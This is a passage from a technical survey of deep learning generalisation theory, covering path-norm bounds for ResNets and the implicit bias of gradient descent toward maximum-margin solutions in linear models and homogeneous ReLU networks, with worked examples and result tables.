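| ResNet101 | 0.19 | overflow | $2.9\times10^{9}$ |
| ResNet152 | 0.23 | overflow | $8.9\times10^{10}$ |

The factor alone does not make the bound uninformative. For ResNet18, the bound would be informative if the path norm were about 10, but the actual path norm makes it about 30 orders of magnitude too large. For the deeper networks, the path norm exceeded the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about $3\times10^{38}$. A path norm of $10^{30}$ does not require enormous weights, since an average factor of 46 per layer over 18 layers is enough. For classification error, the bound divides the path norm by the margin threshold $\gamma$, and no choice of $\gamma$ made the bound informative.

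Removing weights lowers the path norm, because setting a weight to zero eliminates every path through it. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly deleted the smallest weights of ResNet18 and retrained the rest. Each round lowered the path norm by between half and one order of magnitude. After 19 rounds it had fallen by 13 orders of magnitude, to about $10^{17}$. For the first 11 rounds the sparse network was more accurate on test images than the dense one. Good accuracy therefore doesn't require a path norm as large as the dense network's, but the lowest value reached is still about 16 orders of magnitude too large.

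Part of the excess comes from the proof's worst case, in which every input activates every path. A max-pooling unit over nine inputs passes on only one of them, yet the norm counts the paths through all nine. The proof also doesn't account for convolutional layers reusing the same weights across the image. Gonon and colleagues suggest averaging over the paths that real inputs activate. They also point to the $\ell_2$ path norm, which is far smaller, but a bound based on it would also have to depend on the width for networks with more than two layers.

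The path norm has problems besides its size. It roughly increased with depth across the pretrained networks, although larger networks often generalise better, and it showed no clear trend with the number of training images. In large-scale tests of how well it ranks trained networks, it did better than products of layer norms.

### Path-norm bounds in 2025 and 2026

So far, path norms have produced bounds below 1 only for small problems. Lei and Xie obtained such bounds for two-layer networks by measuring the path norm from the initial weights. Under Kaiming initialisation, the standard path norm (with $\ell_2$ norms for the weights into each unit) is already about $1.6\sqrt H$ before training, where $H$ is the number of hidden units. For their widest MNIST network this is roughly 820, which gives a bound of about 29 for 13,007 images. The path norm of the distance from initialisation barely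 changed with width, and their bound was the only one in the comparison that stayed below 1 in every setting.

Despite this gain, the distance version lacks the invariance to rescaling that originally motivated the path norm. A unit that has not moved contributes zero, but if we double its input weights and halve its output weight, it counts as having moved even though the function is the same.

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, accounted for the rescaling symmetry in PAC-Bayes bounds. Rescaling a single unit can make the divergence between the noisy trained weights and the prior arbitrarily large. They proved that the bound remains valid if this divergence is replaced by the one between the corresponding distributions over path products and weight signs, which is never larger. The signs are necessary because flipping the signs of all weights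 into and out of a unit preserves every path product but usually changes the function.

The new divergence is hard to compute because a product of Gaussian variables is no longer Gaussian. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore searched for the rescaling that minimises the ordinary divergence, and gave an algorithm that provably finds it. On fully connected networks for MNIST (97.5% average test accuracy) and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (86%), the divergence typically fell by a factor of 4. The bounds fell by a factor of about 2, as expected if they grow with the square root of the divergence, and some that had been vacuous dropped below 1. These guarantees apply to networks with random noise in their weights.

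Other results concern networks trained with an explicit path-norm penalty. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) gives matching upper and lower bounds for multilayer networks of this kind. The bounds hold for any activation with limited slope, although the rescaling argument for the penalty applies only to ReLU-like units. *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) bounds the error of two-layer networks that minimise squared error plus an $\ell_1$ path penalty, assuming the true function is smooth. Neither result explains why networks trained without the penalty generalise.

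The symmetry also helps bound how much a network's output changes when its weights change, which matters for pruning and for storing weights at low precision. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) proves such a bound in terms of path products for ResNets and other modern ReLU networks.

Path-norm theory still does not cover attention, the central operation of transformers. An attention layer computes weights from its input and applies them to the same input, so its output is no longer a sum of fixed path products times input coordinates. The softmax that produces these weights also does not satisfy the scaling rule $\phi(ct)=c\,\phi(t)$. Recent bounds for transformers use other measures. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) describes earlier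 bounds for multilayer attention that depend on layerwise norms and on how strongly each layer can amplify its input. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) combines limits on the rank and norm of the weight matrices.

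## Gradient descent on linear models, 2017 onward

The bounds so far apply to whatever weights training produces, but they are useful only if those weights have small norm. The clearest proofs that training can produce small-norm weights are for linear models.

### Least squares

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero only ever adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the only exact fit it can reach is the shortest one. To see that it does reach it, let the rows of the matrix $X$ be $n$ training inputs with more than $n$ coordinates each, none of them a linear combination of the others, and let the vector $y$ hold the labels. Gradient descent on $\frac12\|Xw-y\|_2^2$ takes the steps

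$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,X^\top(Xw_t-y).$$

The training errors $e_t=Xw_t-y$ obey

$$e_{t+1}=(I-\eta XX^\top)\,e_t.$$

All eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ are positive, so the errors shrink geometrically to zero if $\eta$ is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The weights converge to $w_\infty=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$, the only exact fit that is a linear combination of the inputs.

A linear model can fit a single example with input $(1,2)$ and label 5 using the weights $(5,0)$ or $(3,1)$, which have lengths 5 and 3.16. Gradient descent from zero moves in the direction of the input and converges to the weights $(1,2)$, which have length 2.24. With a step size of 0.1, the error and the distance to the final weights both halve at every step.

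### Classification without a finite solution

Classifiers are usually trained on the logistic loss or its multiclass version, cross-entropy, and the argument fails for these losses. Let $z_i=y_ix_i$ be the label-adjusted inputs, so that $w$ classifies example $i$ correctly when $w\cdot z_i>0$. If the data are linearly separable, some $w$ classifies every example correctly. Doubling such a $w$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite $w$ minimises the loss, and the norm of the weights grows without limit during training. The predictions, however, depend only on the direction of $w$.

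Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, published at a conference in 2018, worked out this direction. For separable data, a loss with an exponential tail (such as the logistic loss), a small enough fixed step size and any starting point, they proved that

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|_2^2\ \text{ subject to }\ w\cdot z_i\ge1\ \text{for all }i.$$

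The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The vector $\hat w$ is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, an older classification method that solves for it explicitly. Among weight vectors of length 1, the one in the direction of $\hat w$ has the largest minimum margin, $1/\|\hat w\|_2$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this separator as the counterpart of the minimum-norm solution in regression.

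This result is relevant to the norm-based theory because the margin bound for linear predictors contains the ratio of the weight norm to the margin, and the maximum-margin separator has the smallest ratio of all classifiers that separate the training data. The starting point eventually stops mattering because the growing term $\hat w\log t$ dominates it, whereas in regression the part of the starting vector perpendicular to the inputs never changes.

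### Why only the closest examples matter

For the exponential loss $\sum_ie^{-w\cdot z_i}$, the downhill direction is

$$-\nabla\mathcal L(w)=\sum_ie^{-w\cdot z_i}\,z_i,$$

so each example pulls on the weights with a strength of $e^{-w\cdot z_i}$. Suppose $w$ has length $r$ and two examples have margins of 1 and 2 per unit of length. The second pulls $e^{-r}$ times as hard as the first, which is about 1/22,000 at $r=10$. As the weights grow, only the examples with the smallest margin still count. These are the support vectors.

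If the direction of $w$ converges, its limit must therefore be a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, since the later updates outweigh all the earlier ones. When this limit is rescaled so that the support vectors have margin 1, all the other examples have a larger margin. Together, these properties are the first-order conditions, or Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, for the problem that defines $\hat w$. The problem is convex, so a point that satisfies them is the optimum.

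The logarithm comes from the same formula. When $w\approx\hat w\log t$, each support vector has a loss of about $e^{-\log t}=1/t$. The updates are then of order $1/t$, and their sum grows like $\log t$. The rest of the proof, which is most of its length, shows that the direction converges and that the neglected terms stay small.

### A two-point example

Take the label-adjusted inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, with the exponential loss $e^{-w_1}+e^{-2w_2}$. Under gradient flow each weight evolves separately, with $\dot w_1=e^{-w_1}$ and $\dot w_2=2e^{-2w_2}$. Starting from zero, the solution is

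$$w_1=\ln(1+t),\qquad w_2=\tfrac12\ln(1+4t).$$

The shortest $w$ satisfying $w_1\ge1$ and $2w_2\ge1$ is $\hat w=(1,\tfrac12)$, so the maximum-margin direction has $w_2/w_1=0.5$. In the table, the normalised margin is the smaller of the two margins divided by the length of $w$.

| Time $t$ | $w_2/w_1$ | Angle to maximum-margin direction | Normalised margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 22.7° | 0.653 | 0.70 |
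| 100 | 0.65 | 6.4° | 0.839 | 0.012 |
| $10^6$ | 0.55 | 2.3° | 0.876 | $1.25\times10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.525 | 1.1° | 0.885 | $1.25\times10^{-12}$ |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0° | 0.894 | 0 |

For large $t$ the ratio is close to $\frac12+\ln2/\ln t$, so it falls to 0.51 only when $t$ reaches $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The remainder $\rho(t)$ tends to $(0,\ln 2)$ rather than to zero, so the direction improves only because the rest of the vector keeps growing.

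Soudry and colleagues proved that the loss falls like $1/t$, while for almost all datasets the distance to the maximum-margin direction and the shortfall in the margin shrink only like $1/\log t$. They also constructed data on which these rates are tight.

### What the result explains

People who train neural networks often continue long after the training error has reached zero, because the test error may still improve. The theorem offers a reason for this, since the classifier may still be changing and its margin growing even when the training loss is tiny.

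Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem does not cover the whole network, though it would apply to the last layer if the layers below it stopped changing and their outputs were separable.

| Epoch | Validation error | Validation loss | Training error | Training loss | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.4% | 0.52 | 4% | 0.1 | 13.6 |
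| 100 | 10.4% | 0.55 | 1.2% | 0.03 | 16.5 |
| 200 | 11.1% | 0.77 | 0.6% | 0.02 | 19.6 |
| 400 | 9.1% | 0.77 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 8.92% | 1.01 | 0% | $10^{-4}$ | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 8.9% | 1.18 | 0% | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 27.5 |

From epoch 400 to epoch 4,000, validation error fell by only 0.2 percentage points, while validation loss more than doubled. The theorem also predicts this increase, because if the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows in proportion to the length of $w$, and so like $\log t$. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using validation error rather than validation loss to decide when to stop.

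### What the slow rate leaves open

The $1/\log t$ rate guarantees very little at any realistic number of steps. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, calculated how long gradient descent must run before the rate alone ensures a positive margin on every example. If inputs have length at most 1 and the best possible margin is $\gamma$, this takes at least on the order of $e^{1/\gamma}$ steps, up to a constant in the exponent. For $\gamma=0.01$, $e^{1/\gamma}$ is about $10^{43}$. As far as the rate shows, gradient descent might in principle overfit badly before then.

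Shamir proved that it doesn't, by asking for a large margin instead of the largest. Suppose gradient flow from zero has reached a loss of $\varepsilon$, averaged over the examples. A separator with margin $\gamma$, scaled up to length $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma$, has an exponential loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on every example. Because the loss is convex, gradient flow never moves away from a point whose loss is at most its own, so the current weights are at most twice as long as that separator. At most a share $p$ of the examples can have a loss of $\varepsilon/p$ or more. All the others have a normalised margin above

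$$\frac\gamma2\cdot\frac{\ln(p/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

When the loss is $10^{-6}$, for instance, at least 99% of the examples have a margin above $\gamma/3$. With $m$ training examples, a standard margin bound then limits the test error after time $T$ to the order of $1/(\gamma^2T)+1/(\gamma^2m)$, up to logarithms. The same holds for gradient descent and SGD. The bound falls with the training loss until $T$ is about $m$, then stays low however long training continues.

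The guarantee requires the true distribution, and not only the sample, to be separable with margin $\gamma$. This rules out mislabelled data, for which the long-run limit of gradient descent can be a poor classifier. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs with noisy labels and at least as many parameters as examples, so that the training data are separable although the true distribution is not. Gradient descent stopped at the right time approaches the lowest possible test error as the sample grows. If it keeps running, its logistic loss on new data grows without bound. For a broad class of these problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to come close to the lowest possible error, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

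These theorems show that a good stopping time exists but give no rule for finding it, because it depends on the true parameters. The same work also connects early stopping to the norm by showing that, for smooth convex losses in general, each point on the gradient descent path corresponds to a solution with an explicit $\ell_2$ penalty. The norms of the two solutions differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45°.

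### Other losses and faster schedules

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, asked whether a different loss would speed up convergence to the maximum-margin separator. Under technical conditions, gradient descent still converges to this separator if the tail of the loss falls faster than every inverse power of the margin. With a polynomial tail it may not, because examples far from the decision boundary keep too much influence on the gradient. At a fixed step size, none of the losses they analysed improves on the $1/\log t$ rate of the exponential tail.

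Changing the step size helps far more. The updates are slow because the gradient shrinks with the loss, so Nacson and colleagues made the step size inversely proportional to the gradient's norm. For the exponential loss, the margin then converges at a rate of $\log t/\sqrt t$. In the two-point example, dividing the speed of gradient flow by the current loss leaves the path unchanged but shortens the time to reach a ratio of 0.51 from $10^{30}$ to about 87. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a simple schedule of increasing step sizes, fixed in advance, makes the loss fall exponentially.

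### Large step sizes

The original theorem assumes steps small enough for the loss to fall every time. In practice, people often train neural networks with larger steps, so that the loss goes up and down but falls overall, a regime known as the edge of stability. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (Wu, Braverman and Lee, 2023) proves that, under mild conditions on the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction at any constant step size, again at a rate of $1/\log t$. The constants in the bounds can grow exponentially with the step size.

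The form of the loss matters for large steps, although it made no difference for small ones. For example, the label-adjusted inputs $(0.1,1)$ and $(0.1,-1)$ have maximum-margin direction $(1,0)$. With the exponential loss, a step size of 4 and starting weights $(0,1)$, the second weight goes from 1 to −8.4 and then to about 15,700. It overshoots further each time, and neither the loss nor the direction converges. With the logistic loss, each example contributes at most 1 in size to the second weight's gradient, and that weight never exceeds 4 in size.

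Large steps can also speed up training. In 2024 Jingfeng Wu, Peter Bartlett, Matus Telgarsky and Bin Yu showed that with step size $\eta$ the loss oscillates for at most on the order of $\eta$ steps, then falls steadily at a rate of about $1/(\eta t)$. Michael Crawshaw and Mingrui Liu proved that in two dimensions the length of the oscillating phase doesn't depend on $\eta$ once $\eta$ is large, and conjectured the same for every dimension. Wen, Wen and Teng disproved the conjecture in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026). For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and a small enough margin, the oscillating phase lasts on the order of $(\log\eta)^{\min(n-2,\,d-2)}$ steps in the worst case. An example that has almost stopped contributing to the updates can regain its influence while the others drive them, and this can happen repeatedly.

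Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, independently proved a bound that is also a power of $\log\eta$. With a margin of 0.1 and data of rank 10, their exponent is 37, while that of Wen and colleagues would be 8. At $\eta=10^6$, Gong and Li's bound is then above $10^{42}$ steps, against about $6\times10^9$ for the bound from 2024. They also note that there is no oscillation when the margin is at least $1/\sqrt2$ for inputs of length at most 1. Any two label-adjusted inputs are then at most 90° apart, so no update can reduce a margin.

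These results concern the loss. Any separator can reach an arbitrarily low loss if its weights are scaled up enough, so fast convergence of the loss does not by itself imply that the weights point close to the maximum-margin direction.

### Early alignment

In the two-point example, the weights start 37° from the maximum-margin direction and are within 6.4° of it by $t=100$. Most of the turning happens early, and the $1/\log t$ rate describes only the slow convergence afterward. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, saw the same pattern in simulations and tried to prove that it holds in general for small step sizes.

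The theorem guarantees much less than the simulations show. For inputs of length at most 1, it guarantees that the cosine of the angle between the weights and the maximum-margin direction reaches about $\gamma$, or about $\sqrt\gamma$ for the most favourable data. With $\gamma=0.1$, these are angles of 84° and 72°. The 84° guarantee is no better than the classical one for the perceptron, a much older learning rule.

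The guaranteed time is also less favourable than its short form, $O(\exp(\exp(-\delta)))$ for a cosine of $1-\delta$, which hides constants in the exponents. Written out, the time needed to raise the cosine by $\Delta$ is

$$\frac{1}{\mathcal L(0)\gamma^2}\exp\Big\{(\rho\gamma^2+\log2)\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{2\Delta}{\kappa\gamma^2}\Big)-1\Big]\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal L(0)$ is the initial loss, $\rho$ the initial length of the weights and $\kappa$ a positive constant no larger than $\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the inner exponential is at least $e^{200}$, so the bound exceeds the length of any possible training run. Bao also proved a lower bound on the time with the same doubly exponential form, but its constants are very different, so the two leave a wide gap. Bao names a stronger guarantee on the angle as an open question and suggests that larger steps might speed up the alignment,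 which the proof does not cover.

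## Gradient descent on deep ReLU networks, 2019 onward

On separable data, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the direction with the largest margin relative to the norm of the weights. A deep network's output is not linear in its weights, so its margins and weight norm grow at different rates, and the margin must be normalised differently. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, found a normalisation that works at any depth.

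### The normalised margin

A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by $c>0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. A ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms has this property, because each layer contributes one factor of $c$. Convolutional networks can have it too, and bias terms in the first layer do no harm. Since rescaling multiplies every margin by $c^L$ without changing any prediction, Lyu and Li divided the smallest training margin by the same power of the weight norm:

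$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i q_i(\theta)}{\|\theta\|_2^L},\qquad q_i(\theta)=y_if_\theta(x_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of all the weights, so $\|\theta\|_2^2$ is the sum of squares that weight decay penalises. On the input 1 with label $+1$, the one-unit network $v\,\phi(ux)$ has the normalised margin $uv/(u^2+v^2)$. This margin is 0.5 for $u=v=1$ but only about 0.01 for $u=10$, $v=0.1$, although both settings compute the same function.

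Lyu and Li's main assumptions were that the network is homogeneous, that the loss has an exponential tail (as the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses do), and that at some time $t_0$ the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. For the exponential loss summed over the examples, the threshold is 1, because a single misclassified example contributes at least 1. The theorems describe what happens after $t_0$ and do not show that training gets that far.

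The results hold for ReLU networks under gradient flow. Lyu and Li also proved them for gradient descent with small steps, but only for networks whose output is a smooth function of the weights, which excludes ReLU networks.

The smallest margin is awkward to analyse because a different example can take over as the smallest at any moment. Lyu and Li therefore used a smoothed version. For the exponential loss $\mathcal L=\sum_i e^{-q_i}$ it is

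$$\tilde\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L(\theta))}{\|\theta\|_2^L}.$$

With two examples whose margins are 5 and 6, $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ is about 4.69. In general it is at most the smallest margin and at least that margin minus $\log n$. Their main theorem states that, under gradient flow from $t_0$ onward, $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases, the loss tends to zero and the weight norm tends to infinity. The difference between $\tilde\gamma$ and $\bar\gamma$ therefore tends to zero.

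### Why the margin rises

Write $\rho=\|\theta\|_2$. Homogeneity implies that $\theta\cdot\nabla q_i=Lq_i$ (differentiate $q_i(c\theta)=c^Lq_i(\theta)$ with respect to $c$ and set $c=1$). Under gradient flow the norm therefore grows according to

$$\rho\,\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\theta\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=L\sum_i e^{-q_i}q_i\;\ge\;L\,\mathcal L\log\frac1{\mathcal L}.$$

The inequality holds because no margin is smaller than $\log(1/\mathcal L)$. Gradient flow also lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. That speed has an outward part, $d\rho/dt$, and a sideways part $s$ that turns the weight vector without lengthening it, so $-d\mathcal L/dt=(d\rho/dt)^2+s^2$. Combining these facts gives

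$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma=\frac{-d\mathcal L/dt}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}-\frac L\rho\frac{d\rho}{dt}\;\ge\;\frac{L\,s^2}{\rho\,d\rho/dt}\;\ge\;0.$$

Outward movement alone raises $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ at least as fast as $\rho^L$, so it cannot lower the smoothed margin. Any turning strictly raises it.

The same inequality limits how much the weights can turn. The smoothed margin has an upper limit, whereas the norm grows forever, so there must be times at which the direction hardly turns as the norm grows. At those times the gradient points almost exactly along the weights. In the limit, after rescaling, the weights satisfy

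$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla q_i(\theta),\qquad\lambda_i\ge0,\qquad\lambda_i=0\ \text{ whenever } q_i(\theta)>1.$$

These are the KKT conditions for minimising $\frac12\|\theta\|_2^2$ subject to $q_i(\theta)\ge1$ for every example. Weights of norm $B$ with smallest margin 1 have normalised margin $\bar\gamma=B^{-L}$, so the solution to this problem has the largest normalised margin.

Lyu and Li proved that the weight norm grows only like $(\log t)^{1/L}$ and the loss falls like $1/\big(t(\log t)^{2-2/L}\big)$. Setting $L=1$ gives the rates for linear models.

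### Larger margins without better accuracy

Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with plain SGD, once with bias terms in every layer and once with bias terms only in the first, which makes the network homogeneous. At a constant step size of 0.01, both versions fitted the training set after about 100 epochs (passes through the data). Their normalised margins then kept rising, but slowly, so Lyu and Li sped this up by enlarging the step size as the loss shrank. The table follows the homogeneous version under this schedule. It reports a variant of the normalised margin, the smallest training margin divided by the product of the layers' norms. The smoothed form of this variant also never falls once the loss is small enough.

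| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | $5.65\times10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | $1.30\times10^{-4}$ | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | $4.61\times10^{-4}$ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | $1.18\times10^{-3}$ | 99.1% |

The margin grew 21-fold while test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with a version of the 16-layer VGG network, the margin also rose and test accuracy again changed only slightly. Lyu and Li left this mismatch between the margin and the test error for future work. On MNIST, networks trained for longer did withstand larger changes to an image, measured in $\ell_2$ distance, before misclassifying it, on both training and test images.

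### Convergence of the direction

The theorem does not establish that the direction of the weights converges. It covers every point that the direction keeps returning to, but the direction might move between several such points forever. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow keeps the direction circling in this way.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the weights of practical homogeneous networks converge in direction. They assumed that the network's output is definable, a technical condition that excludes functions with endless oscillations. Linear layers, convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling satisfy it. Under the other assumptions of Lyu and Li, the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|_2$ traces a path of finite length, so it converges, and the normalised margin of every training example converges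 too. If the gradients also vary smoothly enough, which again excludes the ReLU, they end up pointing along the weights.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the margins of individual examples stabilised in a homogeneous version of AlexNet. They also stabilised in DenseNet, which has bias terms and skip connections and falls outside the theorem.

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the theory to many non-homogeneous networks. They require the network to be nearly homogeneous, meaning that its departure from homogeneity grows more slowly with the weights than its output can. One example is the network $a\,(x+v\,\phi(ux))$, which has a skip connection. Multiplying its weights by $c$ multiplies the term $ax$ by $c$ and the term $av\,\phi(ux)$ by $c^3$, so for large weights it behaves almost like a homogeneous network of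 order 3.

This result requires a stricter condition on the loss. If the inputs in this example are at most 1 in size, the average exponential loss must fall below $e^{-\|\theta\|_2}/n$ at some time, whereas a homogeneous network only needs to get below $1/n$. From then on, a modified margin rises under gradient flow and the direction converges to a KKT point. Cai and colleagues also proved this for gradient descent with large steps under further technical conditions.

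The limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the leading term alone, which in the example is $av\,\phi(ux)$. The skip connection does not appear in that problem, so the theorem gives little information about a network whose skip connections still carry much of the signal when training stops. The guaranteed error in the modified margin shrinks only like $(\log t)^{-1/M}$ for a network of order $M$. For $M=10$, this factor falls from 0.82 at $t=10^3$ to 0.72 at $t=10^{12}$.

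### A KKT point need not be an optimum

The margin maximization problem is convex for linear classifiers but not for deep networks. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) showed in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that gradient flow can converge to a KKT point of this problem that is not a local optimum.

Their counterexample has the inputs $(1,\frac14)$ and $(-1,\frac14)$, both with label $+1$, and a ReLU network with two hidden units and no biases. Suppose one hidden unit starts active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the other is active on neither. The inactive unit receives no gradient and never changes. The active unit has to fit both inputs, and its input weights turn towards $(0,1)$, the direction halfway between the inputs. In the rescaled limit, this unit has input weights $(0,2)$ and output weight 2, and the other unit's weights are all zero. Both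 margins are $2\cdot2\cdot\frac14=1$, and the squared norm is 8.

Giving each input its own unit would achieve the same margin with a much smaller norm. A unit whose weights point along its input needs a squared norm of only 1.94 for a margin of 1, and it is inactive on the other input. The two units have a total squared norm of 3.88, so the best normalised margin is about 0.26, compared with 0.125 at the limit.

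Even a small step in this direction reduces the norm. By the rescaling argument for weight decay, the smallest squared norm of a unit with input weights $w$ and output weight $v$ is twice the length of $vw$. At the limit, $vw=(0,4)$ for the active unit. Moving it to $(0.1,3.6)$ keeps the first margin at 1 and lowers the second to 0.8. The idle unit can supply the missing 0.2, and the total squared norm drops from 8 to about 7.6. Gradient flow cannot make this move because the idle unit's gradient is zero.

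If the inputs are $(1,\varepsilon)$ and $(-1,\varepsilon)$ instead, the squared norm at the limit is $2/\varepsilon$, while the optimum stays below 4, so the gap grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For the original inputs, the bad starting point has a probability of about 0.6% if the initial weights have no preferred direction. Around 84% of random hidden units are active on exactly one of the two inputs, so a wide network is unlikely to start this way.

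Vardi and colleagues worked out when stronger guarantees hold.

| Network | What gradient flow reaches |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | Global optimum |
| Two-layer fully connected ReLU | Possibly not even a local optimum |
| Two-layer ReLU without shared weights, if every hidden unit has a non-zero input on every example at the limit | Local optimum, possibly not global |
| Two-layer convolutional, under the same condition | Possibly not even a local optimum |
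| Three or more layers with diagonal weight matrices below the output, under the same condition | Possibly not even a local optimum |

### When the limit is the maximum margin

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) gives a stronger result for two-layer networks of infinite width. It represents the hidden units as a probability distribution over their weights, which changes under gradient flow. If the initial distribution covers every direction, the limit has the largest possible margin among all functions whose variation norm is at most 1. Up to a factor of 2, the variation norm is the two-layer representation cost with the bias terms included in the penalty. So in this setting, training without a penalty finds the function that weight decay favours.

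The proof assumes that the distribution of directions and the relative influence of the training examples both converge. It also requires activations smoother than the ReLU, such as the squared ReLU, and gives no estimate of the training time.

Training only the output layer leads instead to the maximum margin for a kernel norm. Chizat and Bach proved that if the labels depend on only a few directions in the input, the margin in the variation norm does not shrink as irrelevant coordinates are added, but they found no such guarantee for the kernel. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the difference with a ReLU network of 1,000 hidden units. The inputs form clusters on a grid in two coordinates, each cluster has a random label, and any other coordinates are noise. In two dimensions, training both layers gave a decision boundary made of straight pieces, while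 training only the output layer gave a smooth curve.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, proved that gradient flow from small initial weights converges to the global maximum of the normalised margin for finite networks of any width, and that the resulting classifier is linear. The networks use the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The data are very special, since they must be linearly separable and include, for every training input $x$, the input $-x$ with the opposite label.

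The result is sensitive to small changes in the data, since Lyu and colleagues showed that adding three points to a linearly separable dataset can lead gradient flow to a linear classifier whose margin is not the largest. The network then learns a simpler function than the maximum-margin one, so in this case the implicit bias is not towards the largest normalised margin.

### From the margin to the bound

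The bound of Golowich and colleagues contains the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, while the normalised margin contains the norm of all the weights together. The inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, applied to the squared layer norms, connects them:

$$\prod_{\ell=1}^L\|W_\ell\|_F\;\le\;\Big(\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^L\|W_\ell\|_F^2\Big)^{L/2}=\frac{\|\theta\|_2^L}{L^{L/2}}.$$

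Now set the margin threshold in the bound to the smallest training margin, so that no training example falls below it. Leaving aside the small cost of choosing the norm and threshold after training, the test error is at most a sampling term plus twice the complexity term

$$\frac{R\,(\sqrt{2L\log2}+1)\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_F}{\sqrt n\,\min_iq_i}\;\le\;\frac{R\,(\sqrt{2L\log2}+1)}{\sqrt n\;L^{L/2}\;\bar\gamma}.$$

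Doubling the normalised margin halves the right-hand side. Since $\bar\gamma(t)\ge\tilde\gamma(t)\ge\tilde\gamma(t_0)$, the right-hand side is also bounded by a constant after $t_0$, however large the weights become.

Little is lost in the inequality late in training. The output is proportional to the scale of each layer separately, so under gradient flow on the exponential loss every layer obeys the same equation,

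$$\frac{d}{dt}\|W_\ell\|_F^2=2\sum_ie^{-q_i}q_i.$$

The differences between the squared layer norms therefore never change, and they matter less as the norms grow. If two layers start with squared norms 1 and 9, the product of their norms is 3 and the bound on it is 5. Once both squared norms have grown by 100, the product is 104.9 and the bound is 105.

Gradient flow thus lowers the norm-based bound, or at least an upper limit on it, without a norm penalty. This does not guarantee that the bound becomes small enough. No output can exceed $R\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_F$, so the complexity term is at least $(\sqrt{2L\log2}+1)/\sqrt n$, which is 0.021 for ten layers and 50,000 examples. Only a network whose matrices all have rank 1 and are aligned with one another can reach this minimum. For matrices with several large singular values, the product of the norms still grows exponentially with depth.

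If the bound applied to the convolutional network in the MNIST experiment, trained on 60,000 images, its complexity term would fall from about 240 at epoch 38 to about 12 at epoch 10,000 as the margin rose. This assumes $R=1$, which is less than the length of a typical MNIST image. The bound would still be vacuous, and the test error rose slightly over the same epochs.

### Proofs that control the norm throughout training

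A full explanation would also cover training before the network fits the data. Several papers prove that some measure of the weights stays bounded from the first step, and use this to bound the test loss.

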